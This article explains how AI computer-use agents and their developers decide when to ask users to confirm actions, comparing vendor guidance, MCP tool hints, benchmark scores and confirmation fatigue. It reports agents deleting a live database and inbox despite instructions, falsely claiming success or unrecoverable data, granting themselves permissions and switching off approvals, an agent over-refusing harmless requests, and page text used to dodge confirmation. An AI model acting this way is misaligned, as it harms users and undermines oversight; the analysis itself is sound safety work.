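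OpenAI used watch mode where mistakes could do more harm, and gave accidentally sharing sensitive information by email as an example. A user who is watching can catch problems that asking before "Send" would not cover, such as the agent opening a malicious link or copying text from a private message into a search box. Even in watch mode, Operator was still supposed to ask for confirmation before it sent anything.

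Its weakness is that software can detect activity but not attention. A user who moved the mouse now and then while talking on the phone could keep Operator running without reading the screen.

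## Who decides that an action counts as consequential

Suppose the agent in the flight errand reaches a page with a button marked "Continue". Clicking it might charge $420 if the airline has the user's card on file, or it might just open the seat map. Developer guidance tells the agent to confirm consequential actions, but the model sends the application only a request to click a certain spot on the screen. Depending on the system, the model, a separate safety service, the developer who built the tool, or the application's own code may decide whether that click is consequential.

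### What the guidance means by "consequential"

In its late-2026 computer-use guide, OpenAI tells developers to "confirm consequential actions". It gives purchases, data transmission and destructive changes as examples, then adds "other actions that are hard to reverse". But purchases are not always hard to reverse, since many shops will cancel an order within the hour.

The guide refers developers to the three lists of actions for specific requirements, but those lists don't use the word "consequential". OpenAI introduces the strictest list of confirmations with "actions such as", so developers have to judge whether an unlisted action resembles the listed ones.

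Google's sample instruction comes closer to defining consequential actions by list. Google has the agent ask the user about actions in the listed categories and otherwise continue until it completes "the non-consequential task". In effect, any action not on the list counts as non-consequential, however much damage it could do.

OpenAI defines "consequential" even less in its advice on connecting ChatGPT to other services. *Production notes on GPT Actions* gives one example, booking and paying for a hotel room. *Build an MCP server* tells developers to require confirmation for "consequential write actions" but doesn't say which ones those are. OpenAI was already vague when it launched Operator. According to Futurism, OpenAI promised that the agent would ask before "any significant action", such as submitting an order or sending an email.

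ChatGPT users face a similar problem with the setting "Allow low-risk actions", which lets ChatGPT use a connected app without asking about each step. OpenAI says an action may need more review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be difficult to undo. But every connected app is another service, so the first criterion, read literally, would cover almost any change. OpenAI must therefore use a different threshold, which it doesn't publish. Under this setting, ChatGPT may also refuse some riskier actions instead of asking the user to confirm them.

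### The model decides

The model has the most context because it has the user's request, the conversation and the page. It can infer that a "Continue" button under a price and the last four digits of a card probably means "pay". It can also detect combinations that nobody thought to put on a list, such as a familiar bill with new bank details.

The agent still can't observe what the airline's server will do after the click. OpenAI points out that a model rarely has information about the user's full situation or the safeguards outside the conversation. For example, the conversation may not show that the user's account holds only $430, or that the company's travel office checks every booking.

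A model that misreads a page also tends to make two errors at once, choosing the wrong action and failing to request confirmation. If it mistakes the payment page for the seat map, it will click the wrong button without asking the user. Gemini attaches an `intent` to each action, a short statement of why it chose that step. An application that scanned these statements for signs of a purchase would miss the mistake, because the model would write something like "Continue to seat selection".

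A website can also influence the decision. An attacker could avoid a confirmation request without giving the agent a new task. A line such as "You will not be charged at this step" might be enough to make the agent mistake a purchase for a preview.

### A safety service decides

Google's safety system is a check outside the model. It can attach its verdict on a proposed action as a `safety_decision`, which has two fields:

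- `decision` holds the classification, such as `require_confirmation`;
- `explanation` holds the text that the application shows the user.

The application returns its acknowledgement as a single field, `safety_acknowledgement`, set to true. Unlike a signed AP2 mandate, this field doesn't identify who agreed or record what they read. Google's service can therefore require a confirmation, but it has to rely on the application's report that a person gave one.

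Developers can also misread the fields. According to Google's May 2026 documentation, an allowed action may arrive with or without a `safety_decision`. Yet Google's sample code, then and now, checks only whether the field is present, not what it contains. An application that copied this check would ask the user to confirm actions the service had explicitly allowed. If a blocked action arrived in the same format, the application would let the user approve it.

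OpenAI has a comparable mechanism called `pending_safety_checks`. *Drive a browser with OpenAI Computer Use*, a guide from Steel, a company that hosts browsers for agents, explains that a sensitive action won't take effect until the application returns the IDs of its safety checks. Steel's starter program returns them all automatically, but the company tells developers to turn this off and involve a person before real use. One of OpenAI's own samples is safer by default because it stops when a check is pending, and OpenAI advises developers to add human approval only once their application can handle it.

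A separate service is useful mainly because it may not repeat the model's mistake, but its main weakness is that outsiders can't predict its decisions. Google publishes one line on each of its seven policies, but not the threshold for asking or how much of the conversation the service uses. If the service relies mainly on the proposed click and the screenshot, it could miss a $400 limit the user set ten minutes earlier.

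#### Switching off a policy

Developers switch off policies by listing them in the `disabled_safety_policies` setting. Google allows this only for "select policies", which it does not name. It describes the setting as a preference, so the service may still require confirmation.

Google's documentation was stricter in May 2026. It had no such setting, and Google warned developers that under the terms of service "you are not allowed to bypass requests for human confirmation". Developers could add instructions to block more actions or require more confirmations, but Google offered no way to reduce the number of requests. The current page includes the setting and omits the warning, but Google still tells developers to ask the user whenever the service requires confirmation.

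The two positions are compatible. Switching off a policy makes requests less frequent, while bypassing a request means answering it in the user's place.

Even so, the change gives developers, but not users, influence over a decision that Google used to make. A user whose files the agent is reorganising may never learn that the developer switched off the policy on changing data. Google's scan for hidden instructions in screenshots, which blocks the action if it detects any, is also off unless the developer turns it on.

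### The developer labels the tool in advance

When an agent works through a connected app, it usually calls named tools such as `delete_file` instead of clicking on a screen. The tools' developer can label each one before anyone uses it.

#### The flag for GPT actions

OpenAI lets people build custom versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, that can use outside services. The builder describes each operation and can add a flag called `x-openai-isConsequential`. The flag works as follows:

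- **True:** ChatGPT asks every time and doesn't offer an "always allow" button.
- **False:** ChatGPT offers the button, so the user can stop future questions about that operation.
- **Missing:** ChatGPT treats GET operations as false and all others as true.

GET is the standard web method for fetching information, while methods such as POST and DELETE usually send or change it. This makes the default a reasonable guess, but it can be wrong about either kind of method. Many services use POST for complicated searches, so ChatGPT would ask for confirmation every time it ran a harmless lookup. Some services make changes through GET, such as an unsubscribe link that takes effect as soon as someone opens it.

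The builder can correct the default, but also has a reason to misuse that control, because fewer confirmation requests make a product feel smoother and most of the harm from a wrong action falls on the user. In *How to Disable Confirmation Requirement for External Service Calls in Custom GPT*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one builder confirms that setting the flag to false works on a POST operation, and another calls it "a game changer".

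Microsoft 365 Copilot uses the same flag. Microsoft's general rule is that developers should set it to true for every operation with side effects in an outside system. But Microsoft's example on the same page sets it to false for creating a reminder. A user who chose "Always allow" would then never see the date of a new reminder, even one for medication, before Copilot created it.

Microsoft also lets the developer write the question Copilot asks. If the developer doesn't, Copilot shows the function's description from the plugin's settings. Because of a copying mistake, Microsoft's reminder example describes the operation as "Create a new budget with a specified name and due date". If a developer made the same mistake in the plugin's settings, Copilot would create a reminder after asking the user to approve a budget. Copilot does show the data it is about to send, so the user could notice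 the mistake.

#### The hints in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools. A *server* offers the tools, and a *client*, such as ChatGPT, calls them. Since March 2025, servers have been able to attach four true-or-false hints to each tool. The project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), gives their defaults and examples of how a client might use them:

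| Hint | What it indicates when true | Default | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may be destructive | True | Warn before running |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems | True | Check the results for untrusted content |

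A client that followed these defaults would treat any unlabelled tool as able to destroy data, so it would ask the user even before checking the forecast with a weather tool. Many servers leave their tools unlabelled, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults. Vaughan (2026), in *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, writes that a coding agent without shared labels has to ask about everything or assume that everything is safe.

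Developers also disagree about what "destructive" means. Model Context Protocol's reference for programmers contrasts destructive changes with "only additive updates". OpenAI tells developers to use the label when a tool can cause outcomes that are irreversible or difficult to reverse. Sending an email adds a message and deletes nothing, so it isn't destructive under the protocol's definition, but it is under OpenAI's. Renaming a folder is destructive under the protocol's definition because it overwrites the old name, but not under OpenAI's, because the user can restore the name in seconds. If a client warned only about destructive tools, whether the user saw a warning before the email was sent would depend on which definition the developer had read.

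OpenAI checks the labels when developers submit plugins, and reports that wrong or missing labels are a common reason for rejection. Developers can also mislabel tools in good faith. In *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, another forum thread, a developer had labelled a tool as read-only even though it opened a temporary session on the developer's server. The user would probably never have noticed the session, but the developer planned to change the label because the tool created something.

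Outside such reviews, a server could label a tool as read-only even though it deletes the user's files. The protocol therefore requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, pointed out when reviewing the original proposal that this limits the hints' value, because a client can't do much with a flag it has no reason to trust. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, most clients in practice treat a server as trusted once the user has chosen to install it.

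Even when a tool is labelled accurately, whether the user sees a confirmation request can depend on the device. One developer reports in *Android ChatGPT blocks Apps SDK widget app destructive tool before MCP* that ChatGPT requested confirmation on the web and on iPhones for a tool called `delete_zone`, which was labelled as destructive, but blocked it on Android without asking.

#### One label for many actions

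A label describes a tool, but the risk often depends on how the agent uses it. For example, a tool called `send_request` sends whatever the agent specifies to an airline's server, so the agent could use it to search for fares or to buy a ticket. If the developer labels the tool as read-only, purchases may go through without the user's confirmation, but if it is labeled as destructive, the user may have to approve every search.

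OpenAI recommends a separate tool for each distinct action, such as `list_projects` and `update_project`, which largely avoids the problem. But developers can't split a browser's `click` tool this way, because what a click does depends on the page.

The risk also depends on what else the agent can do. A tool that searches email is fairly safe by itself, but it becomes dangerous in a session where the agent also reads content from strangers and can send information out, because a prompt injection can then lead to data theft. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Researchers demonstrated the danger with a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool for running code. The labels in such a session could all be accurate and still not show the danger.

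One proposed defence is for the client to track whether the agent has read untrusted content during the session. Once it has, the client could require approval for any action that might send data out, including some it would have allowed earlier. An MCP working group with members from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic is also considering labels that software evaluates when the agent uses a tool, which would let the client distinguish a search from an order in a `send_request` call.

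### The application enforces its own list

The application's code ultimately determines whether an action happens, because the code has to carry it out. The code's rules can be narrow. In one OpenAI sample, the model has to open the details of a parcel on a test page. The program allows screenshots and left clicks, and before each click it looks up the position of the one permitted control and checks that the click will land inside it. It blocks everything else, including scrolling and typing.

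The visitor badge sample approves or rejects each step with a function called `confirm`. The function returns "yes" if the step matches a fixed list and "no" if it doesn't, without input from a person. That is suitable for a test form, but a developer who reused the function for real purchases would have a program that approved its own actions.

For tasks with only a few possible outcomes, OpenAI offers a feature called Decisions. The application supplies every permitted option in full, such as sending a support ticket to the billing team, to the technical team or for review. The model chooses one, and the application approves and carries it out. No other action is possible, so the developer can decide in advance which options need a person's approval.

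Code can also use facts the model doesn't have or might ignore, such as a company's spending limit. It makes the same decision every time it gets the same input, and text on a web page can't cause it to make an exception.

The program does not understand the page. In the parcel sample, the developer built the page and knew what the control did. On the airline's site, a program could look up the text at the point of the click and find only "Continue". A rule to stop the agent on any page that shows a price and a saved card would also stop it on pages where the button opens the seat map. A rule tied to the payment page's address would be more precise, but it would stop working if the airline changed the address.

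Scripts are harder still to classify, because one script can contain many actions. OpenAI's sample program for running them shows the user each script and asks them to type "yes", instead of classifying the actions. Most users couldn't tell from forty lines of code whether the script would make a purchase. OpenAI calls this approach a conservative demonstration and tells developers that a finished product needs rules for specific actions.

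Many systems combine several of these methods and ask the user if any one of them calls for it. This catches more consequential actions but also produces more unnecessary questions. Suppose the model and a safety service each miss 10% of the actions that need confirmation and stop 5% of harmless ones. Together they could stop up to 10% of harmless actions. If their errors were unrelated, both would miss the same action only 1% of the time, but the figure would probably be higher because both find some actions hard to judge, such as clicking a button marked "Continue". A second check is therefore most useful when it relies on different information from the first.

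### Four everyday actions

OpenAI's and Google's rules for computer use differ on small actions, as this table shows. The table covers only actions that the user has asked for.

| Action | OpenAI's guide | Google's sample instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Archive old emails | No entry | No entry, so go ahead |
| Accept a meeting invitation | Ask, since it represents the user to someone else | Unclear |
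| Add a tip to a food order | Ask before paying | Ask before paying |
| Unsubscribe from a newsletter | Ask | No entry, so go ahead |

**Archiving mail** is easy to reverse, and the closest entry in OpenAI's lists is moving files, which needs no confirmation beyond the user's request. But a request to "archive everything old" could cover 3,000 messages, including an unpaid invoice, which the user can easily restore only if they remember it exists. An agent following Google's sample instruction wouldn't ask for confirmation, but Google's safety system might, because its policy on changing data seems to cover archiving.

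Clicking "Yes" on a meeting invitation updates the user's calendar and usually sends the organiser a reply. Under Google's sample, an agent that treats the click as a change to the user's own calendar would go ahead, while one that treats it as sending a message would ask the user first.

An agent can make a consequential choice as part of another action, such as setting a tip while ordering food. Suppose a delivery site preselects a tip of 20%. Choosing a different amount moves no money until the agent places the order, so the agent asks for confirmation only at payment. If the question gives just the total, the user may approve a tip they didn't choose. If the default is zero instead, the agent could leave it there, which affects the courier's income. That wouldn't count as an action under any of the lists, because the agent didn't do anything.

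The two sets of rules treat unsubscribing in opposite ways, and OpenAI's own guidance is also inconsistent. Its computer-use guide requires confirmation every time, but a GPT that unsubscribed the user through a GET operation would by default offer an "always allow" button.

### Judgement or fixed rules

The disagreements above give some support to people who would rather rely on the model's judgement. A list can cover only the actions its writers foresaw, and no list mentions preselected tips. Lists also require too many confirmations in familiar cases, such as paying a $3 parking ticket. A model with good judgement could pay the ticket without asking and request confirmation before paying the bill with new bank details.

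OpenAI accepts part of this argument. It compares the *Model Spec* to a written constitution, which can't anticipate every case, and expects trust in autonomous systems to depend more and more on broader skills such as avoiding bad surprises. But it also argues that ambiguity becomes more harmful as models act more independently. Explicit rules make behaviour easier to predict and let the public tell whether a surprising action was a mistake or the intended result.

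Whether to ask is partly a question of values, so greater intelligence wouldn't settle it either. Two sensible people could disagree about whether a $3 purchase is worth an interruption. A more capable model might predict each person's preference more accurately, but it would still need a standard for weighing interruptions against mistakes.

OpenAI's own standard for a good rule is that a reader should be able to apply it to a realistic request and produce an answer that another reader would recognise as clearly inside or outside the rule. "Ask before deleting cloud data" comes much closer to that standard than "Confirm consequential actions", which doesn't meet it for archiving mail or accepting a meeting.

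Fixed rules are also easier to audit. If a company requires approval for every payment, an auditor can count the payments that have no matching approval. If it requires approval only for consequential payments, the auditor first has to decide which payments were consequential, perhaps months later and without knowing what was on the screen.

Those who favour leaving the decision to the model's judgement can reply that developers can test that judgement too. OpenAI has published a set of test scenarios for the *Model Spec*, and a developer could test confirmation the same way, by checking whether a model asks the user in a thousand varied cases. That would make the model more predictable, though not as predictable as a rule in code. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

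The best reply to those who favour a fixed list is that applying it still requires judgement. A rule to ask before every purchase is clear, but something still has to recognise that clicking "Continue" will make a purchase. An auditor therefore learns more from finding no unapproved payments than from reading the rule alone.

Supporters of rules can also address unforeseen cases by making confirmation the default for any unlisted action, as MCP's hints do. This is safe in principle, but it brings back unnecessary questions like the one about the weather forecast. It works best where the range of actions is small. A company whose agent only sorts support tickets could require approval for everything else and rarely interrupt anyone, whereas a general browser agent would interrupt its user constantly.

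For a general agent, the most defensible arrangement is probably a fixed list of actions that require confirmation, which the model can add to but not shorten. The application would always ask before a payment it recognised, and the model could also ask about an unusually large tip or a bill with new bank details. Even a manipulated or mistaken model couldn't skip confirmation for an action on the list, though it might fail to ask an extra question. But the agent would still ask about the $3 parking ticket, no matter how good its judgement became. Letting the user shorten the list would solve this, but OpenAI doesn't allow that for payments.

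## How often agents ask when they should

Operator made its 13 errors on 100 everyday prompts before OpenAI added safeguards. With the safeguards in place, OpenAI tested it on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action and reported an average *recall* (the share of cases needing confirmation in which Operator asked for it) of 92%.

At that rate, an agent fails to ask in about one of every twelve cases where it should. If five steps of the flight errand need approval and the failures are independent, the chance that the agent asks at all five is 0.92⁵, or about 66%.

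OpenAI also estimated that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%, but didn't explain the calculation. If mistakes are spread evenly across the cases where an agent should ask, an agent that asks in 92% of those cases can prevent at most 92% of the mistakes. A 90% reduction would then require users to catch about 98% of the mistakes they are asked about, which is a lot to expect of people who may rush their approvals. The estimate would be more plausible if Operator asked more reliably about severe mistakes than minor ones.

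OpenAI didn't publish Operator's *precision*, the share of its questions that were needed. This matters because an agent that asked before every click would have perfect recall. Suppose 50 of an agent's 1,050 actions need confirmation. With 92% recall, it asks before 46 of them. If it also asks before 5% of the 1,000 harmless actions, that adds 50 questions, and more than half of its questions are unnecessary.

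OpenAI did publish a comparable figure for refusals. On its standard test, Operator refused 45% of harmless requests, compared with 10% for GPT-4o, because OpenAI had made it especially cautious. Operator may have asked too many questions for the same reason, but the published figures don't show whether it did.

### Scores for later OpenAI models

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports recall, the share of required confirmations that an agent requested, of 91.0% for the new agent, 90.8% for the original Operator and 92.1% for a later version of Operator. OpenAI considers the 91.0% an underestimate because the test wrongly counted many successful confirmations as failures.

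The agent did much better on the most serious actions. It asked before 100.0% of financial transactions, 100.0% of permission changes and 99.9% of high-stakes messages. OpenAI also checked by hand whether the agent would share sensitive data by mistake, and the agent passed all eight tests. This is weak evidence, because an agent that failed 30% of the time would still pass all eight about once in 17 attempts.

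Until GPT-5.4 in March 2026, OpenAI trained a single confirmation policy into the model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), GPT-5.4 instead learned to follow a policy written in its instructions, so OpenAI can update the policy quickly and developers can adapt it. OpenAI chose not to launch an option that would have let users make the policy stricter in some areas.

OpenAI introduced a new version of the test at the same time, so the new scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2025. The table gives the results from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which also covers earlier models. Sol is the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, and Luna is the cheapest.

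| Model | Financial transactions | High-stakes communication | General confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 99% | 99% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 99% | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 99% | 93% |

The general score barely changed from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6, although the models became much more capable in other ways. The remaining failures might be cases where the policy is unclear, or grading errors like those in the ChatGPT agent test. OpenAI doesn't give examples, so it's hard to tell.

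Small differences between the near-perfect scores for payments matter when agents act often. If the test cases resembled real purchases, someone who had GPT-5.6 Sol make 100 payments a year could expect it to make two without asking, unless the application had its own check.

OpenAI doesn't explain whether needless questions lower any of these scores. When it tested GPT-5.4 on past ChatGPT conversations, it counted needless confirmations as a form of deceptive behaviour because earlier research had. But that test covered conversations in general, so it doesn't provide the missing precision figure for computer use.

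OpenAI also tests whether agents overwrite a user's work, by having a simulated user change the files an agent is working on. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 avoided destroying those changes 90% of the time, up from 86% for GPT-5.4. In a later comparison by OpenAI, GPT-5.5 scored 88% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83%. Each model both finished the task correctly and left the user's changes alone in only 44% of cases. OpenAI had stopped relying on extra-cautious instructions for GPT-5.6 so that it could work more independently.

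### Harm in more difficult tests

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures harm more directly than a confirmation score, which shows only whether the agent asked. OpenAI placed its models in realistic workplace software with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. Every task had a safe solution. OpenAI ran the models with and without the written confirmation policy, which users get by default, and counted how often something went wrong.

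| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Private data sent out | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

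The policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by about 80%, which is strong evidence that telling a model when to ask can work. It was less effective at protecting private data, perhaps because typing a phone number into a form seems less like a decision than pressing "Buy". Astra had fewer bad outcomes without the policy than Sol had with it, so a model's own judgement can matter more than the written rule.

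Sol asked for confirmation before 98% of financial transactions in the ordinary test, but 7.4% of its runs in the relevant workplace tasks ended in an unauthorised transaction. OpenAI designed those tasks to cause mistakes, so the 7.4% isn't an estimate of how often Sol fails in everyday use. Still, a high confirmation score in one setting is little assurance that an agent will ask in a harder one.

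Google published less about confirmation for its first dedicated computer-use model. The *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025) says Google trained the model to recognise high-stakes actions and to follow developers' instructions to ask before taking them. It gives success rates on web browsing tests, such as 69.0% on Online-Mind2Web, but no figure for how often the model asked when it should. An agent could score well on those tests even if it bought things without permission.

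### Whether models can judge an action's impact

To ask at the right moment, a model first has to recognise that an action matters. Researchers at Apple and the University of Washington tested this on mobile apps. Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024), in *From Interaction to Impact*, collected recordings of people doing things such as sending a message or changing account details. Trained annotators then sorted 209 of the recordings into three levels:

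- **Minimal impact:** an agent could do this without asking.
- **Moderate impact:** the annotator would want to confirm the action or see a summary first.
- **Significant impact:** the annotator would want to do it personally.

These levels correspond closely to acting, asking and handing off. The annotators put 26.8% of the actions in the first level, 49.3% in the second and 23.9% in the third.

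The best of the five models tested, a version of GPT-4 that could read screenshots, matched the annotators 58.37% of the time, but only when given the researchers' definitions, worked examples and instructions to reason step by step. It scored 25.84% when asked a plain question. A program that always answered "moderate" would have scored about 49%.

The models often overestimated the impact of harmless actions. For example, GPT-4 rated the impact of clearing an empty calculator history as significant. An agent that made this mistake would ask needless questions, and a recall score would not reveal them.

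These models are now old, but the study also found disagreement between annotators, which better models won't remove. Two annotators looking at the same action agreed on how reversible it was only 55.5% of the time, compared with 95.0% for its overall impact. People may therefore find it easier to agree that an agent should ask than to agree on why, which is a problem for rules that depend on reversibility.

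*WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test on websites. Annotators spent up to an hour exploring each of 193 sites and labelled 4,939 actions as safe, low-risk or high-risk. Adding an item to a cart was low-risk, while sending an email, deleting an account or posting a review was high-risk. The researchers gave each model the definitions of the three labels, the page and the proposed action, and asked it to label the action.

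The models they tried included GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The leading models chose the right label less than 60% of the time and recognised less than 60% of the high-risk actions. That is far below Operator's 92%, but OpenAI had prepared Operator for its own policy, whereas these models were given only a written description of someone else's. Training also helped here. When Zheng and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on their examples, its recall on high-risk actions rose from 20% to 76%, though it still did worse on kinds of website that weren't in its training examples.

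The researchers consider even 95% recall too low for payments and legal commitments, because the check would miss one risky action in 20. OpenAI's general confirmation scores of 91% to 94% are below 95%, but its scores for payments are not.

*WebGuard* lets users choose whether the agent stops for both low-risk and high-risk actions or only for high-risk ones. The dataset contains about twice as many low-risk actions as high-risk ones, so even a perfect checker would stop about three times as often at the more cautious setting. Users would then have to approve actions such as logging out of an account or changing a page's language.

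The same click can be right for one task and wrong for another, so judging the action alone may not be enough. *OSGuard* (2026) therefore gives the checking model the user's request as well as the screen and the proposed action. The model classifies the action as helpful to the task, harmless but unrelated, or unsafe. An unsafe action can still achieve the user's goal. For example, an agent could send an itinerary to the right colleague by making a whole travel folder public.

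### Whether agents act on their own judgement

A model that recognises a risk may still go ahead without asking. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) scores agents on what they do, so recognising a risk earns no points unless it changes the agent's behaviour. An agent gets 3 points if its actions carry almost no risk and zero if they will probably cause severe harm. It loses points for risky actions it takes without the user's permission.

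*DelegationBench* (2026) compares each model's judgement with its behaviour in the same scenarios. It counts both missing and needless questions, using human answers as the standard, and separates requests for permission from requests for information. Without that separation, a model that asks "Which airport?" and then pays without seeking approval would get credit for asking a question.

*DelegationBench* also describes earlier research on four models, in which agents exceeded their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs. This happened more often under ordinary pressure than under prompt injection. Agents that first asked the user exceeded their authority less often, although asking may simply be a sign of a more careful model.

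The user's wording strongly affects how often agents ask. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), an AI system played users who wanted the same tasks done in different ways. On tasks that involved taking an action, agents asked a question in 78% of cases where the user wanted to review the action first, and in 16% of cases where the user told them to act.

The 78% should be higher, because these users had explicitly asked for a review. In more than a fifth of cases the agent didn't ask them, though some agents may have failed before they reached the action. The 16% is harder to assess because whether an agent should ask depends on the action. An agent is right to rename a file without asking, but OpenAI's developer rules require it to ask before making a payment, even when the user has told it to pay.

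*PersonaCUABench* also roughly measures how useful agents' questions are. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and every other model in at most 5%. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, only 24% concerned something the user had left out, while 53% concerned something the user had already specified. The rest were unrelated to the user's requirements.

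A needless question can also make the result worse. In one task, an agent asked which year the user meant. The simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, so the agent failed every time. With the original wording, the agent didn't ask and found the right answer.

When an agent asks too rarely, telling it to ask more may have little effect. In *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), such instructions changed the number of questions by at most 0.3 per task for two fairly small open models, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Qwen3.5-9B. OpenAI's written policy had a much larger effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, probably because OpenAI had trained the model to follow such policies. Developers can't assume that a sample instruction will work equally well in a different model.

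The same benchmark shows why users can't rely on an agent's own report to catch a missed confirmation. Some tasks involved cancelling a subscription on a site that put surveys and offers in the way. The agent failed to cancel in 440 of these attempts, and in 184 of those it told the user that it had succeeded, so a user who believed it would keep paying. The smallest model made 108 of the false reports.

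A test that counts only how often an agent asks for permission can miss cases where it then goes ahead without the user's approval. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra on simulated cybersecurity challenges where it might attack targets outside its assignment. According to OpenAI's card, Astra often tried to ask the user for permission (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of those cases, its reasoning identified the messages as automated.

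An agent can also turn off future requests for confirmation. OpenAI used Astra to replay 54,218 coding tasks from its staff in a simulated environment. In one, a user wanted an hourly helper to fix failing tests and merge the changes when certain conditions were met. Astra gave the helper every available permission in the connected chat, code and task systems, and switched off approval for individual actions. The user hadn't asked for either. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious problems of this kind in 34 of the tasks, about one in 1,600, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

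### Three failures in use

In February 2025, Operator failed to ask for confirmation before placing a $31 egg order through the grocery service Instacart. Geoffrey Fowler, a *Washington Post* columnist, had asked it only to find the cheapest eggs he could have delivered.

The purchase went beyond Fowler's request, and OpenAI's policy required confirmation before any purchase, so the agent should have stopped for either reason. OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguard had failed. The rule was clear, but it depended on the model to recognise when confirmation was needed and ask for it. When the model didn't ask, the shop had no reason to reject an order from Fowler's own account.

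In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze on changes and repeatedly told the agent to do nothing without permission. The agent deleted the live database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told Lemkin the data couldn't be restored, but he found that it could.

Lemkin's instruction was stricter than any of the developers' lists, since it required approval for every change. But he gave it only as text in a conversation, and the agent could still alter the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones. With that separation, an agent that ignores an instruction while testing can destroy only test data.

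**The OpenClaw inbox.** Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, to sort email. In February 2026, Yue told it to suggest messages to archive or delete and to take no action without approval. This instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but on Yue's real inbox the agent began deleting messages in bulk. Yue sent it orders from a phone to stop, but it continued until Yue reached the computer and shut it down.

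Yue traced the failure to *compaction*. A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation gets too long, the software replaces older parts with a summary. The real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and the summary left out the instruction to wait for approval, which the agent had followed until then. A test on a short task would not have exposed the problem. A permission setting enforced by the software would have stayed in place regardless of the conversation's length.

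## Confirmation fatigue and the case for fewer questions

Even an agent that always asks at the right moment depends on the user to read the question. People who see many requests tend to approve later ones without reading them, a problem called *confirmation fatigue*. Unnecessary questions can therefore make an agent less safe, because they get the user into the habit of clicking "Allow" even when a request matters.

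### When a question is worth asking

The earlier comparison of a thank-you email with a medication reminder assumed that users read what they approve. A simple rule allows for users who don't. The agent should ask when:

*p* × *L* × *a* > *c*

- *p* is the chance that the action is unwanted.
- *L* is the loss if the agent carries out an unwanted action.
- *a* is the chance that the user notices the problem when asked.
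- *c* is the cost of interrupting the user.

The left side is the expected saving from asking. For the $420 flight, suppose the agent gets one booking in fifty wrong, a wrong booking wastes the whole fare, and the user catches eight in ten errors. Asking then saves an average of 0.02 × $420 × 0.8, or $6.72. If an interruption costs $0.50, counting lost concentration as well as time, the agent clearly should ask.

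By contrast, the agent should archive an email without asking. If a wrongly archived email costs the user $1 in search time, asking saves 0.02 × $1 × 0.8, which is under two cents.

These figures are invented, but they could change considerably and the question about the flight would still be worth asking. With the other values unchanged, it stops being worth asking only if the agent gets fewer than about one booking in 670 wrong, or if the user notices fewer than about 6% of errors.

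The rule applies to each question separately, but fatigue from answering one question can make the user less attentive to later ones. Suppose asking before archiving each of ten emails saves the user 16 cents in total. If those ten questions lower the user's chance of noticing a wrong flight from 80% to 78%, they cost about 17 cents on the flight alone. The user would be slightly worse off even if answering took no time.

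### How people learn to ignore warnings

Security researchers studied this problem long before AI agents existed, and they call it *habituation*, a weaker response to something a person has seen many times. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains that the brain unconsciously compares each new warning with its memory of earlier ones and gives it less attention if they match.

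Researchers tested whether people pay less attention to repeated warnings by scanning their brains and tracking their eye movements over a five-day working week. Attention fell with repetition and only partly recovered overnight.

In a second experiment, people installed apps on their own phones for three weeks and saw warnings about the permissions each app requested. The permissions included charging purchases to the user's credit card and deleting the user's photos, according to Vance's slides on the experiment. Participants still heeded the warnings much less by the end, so habituation isn't limited to trivial requests.

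People can also miss a change in a familiar message. Vance and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession before its text changed, and only 14% noticed the change immediately. Someone who has approved twenty bill payments in the same dialog box could easily overlook a new recipient in the twenty-first.

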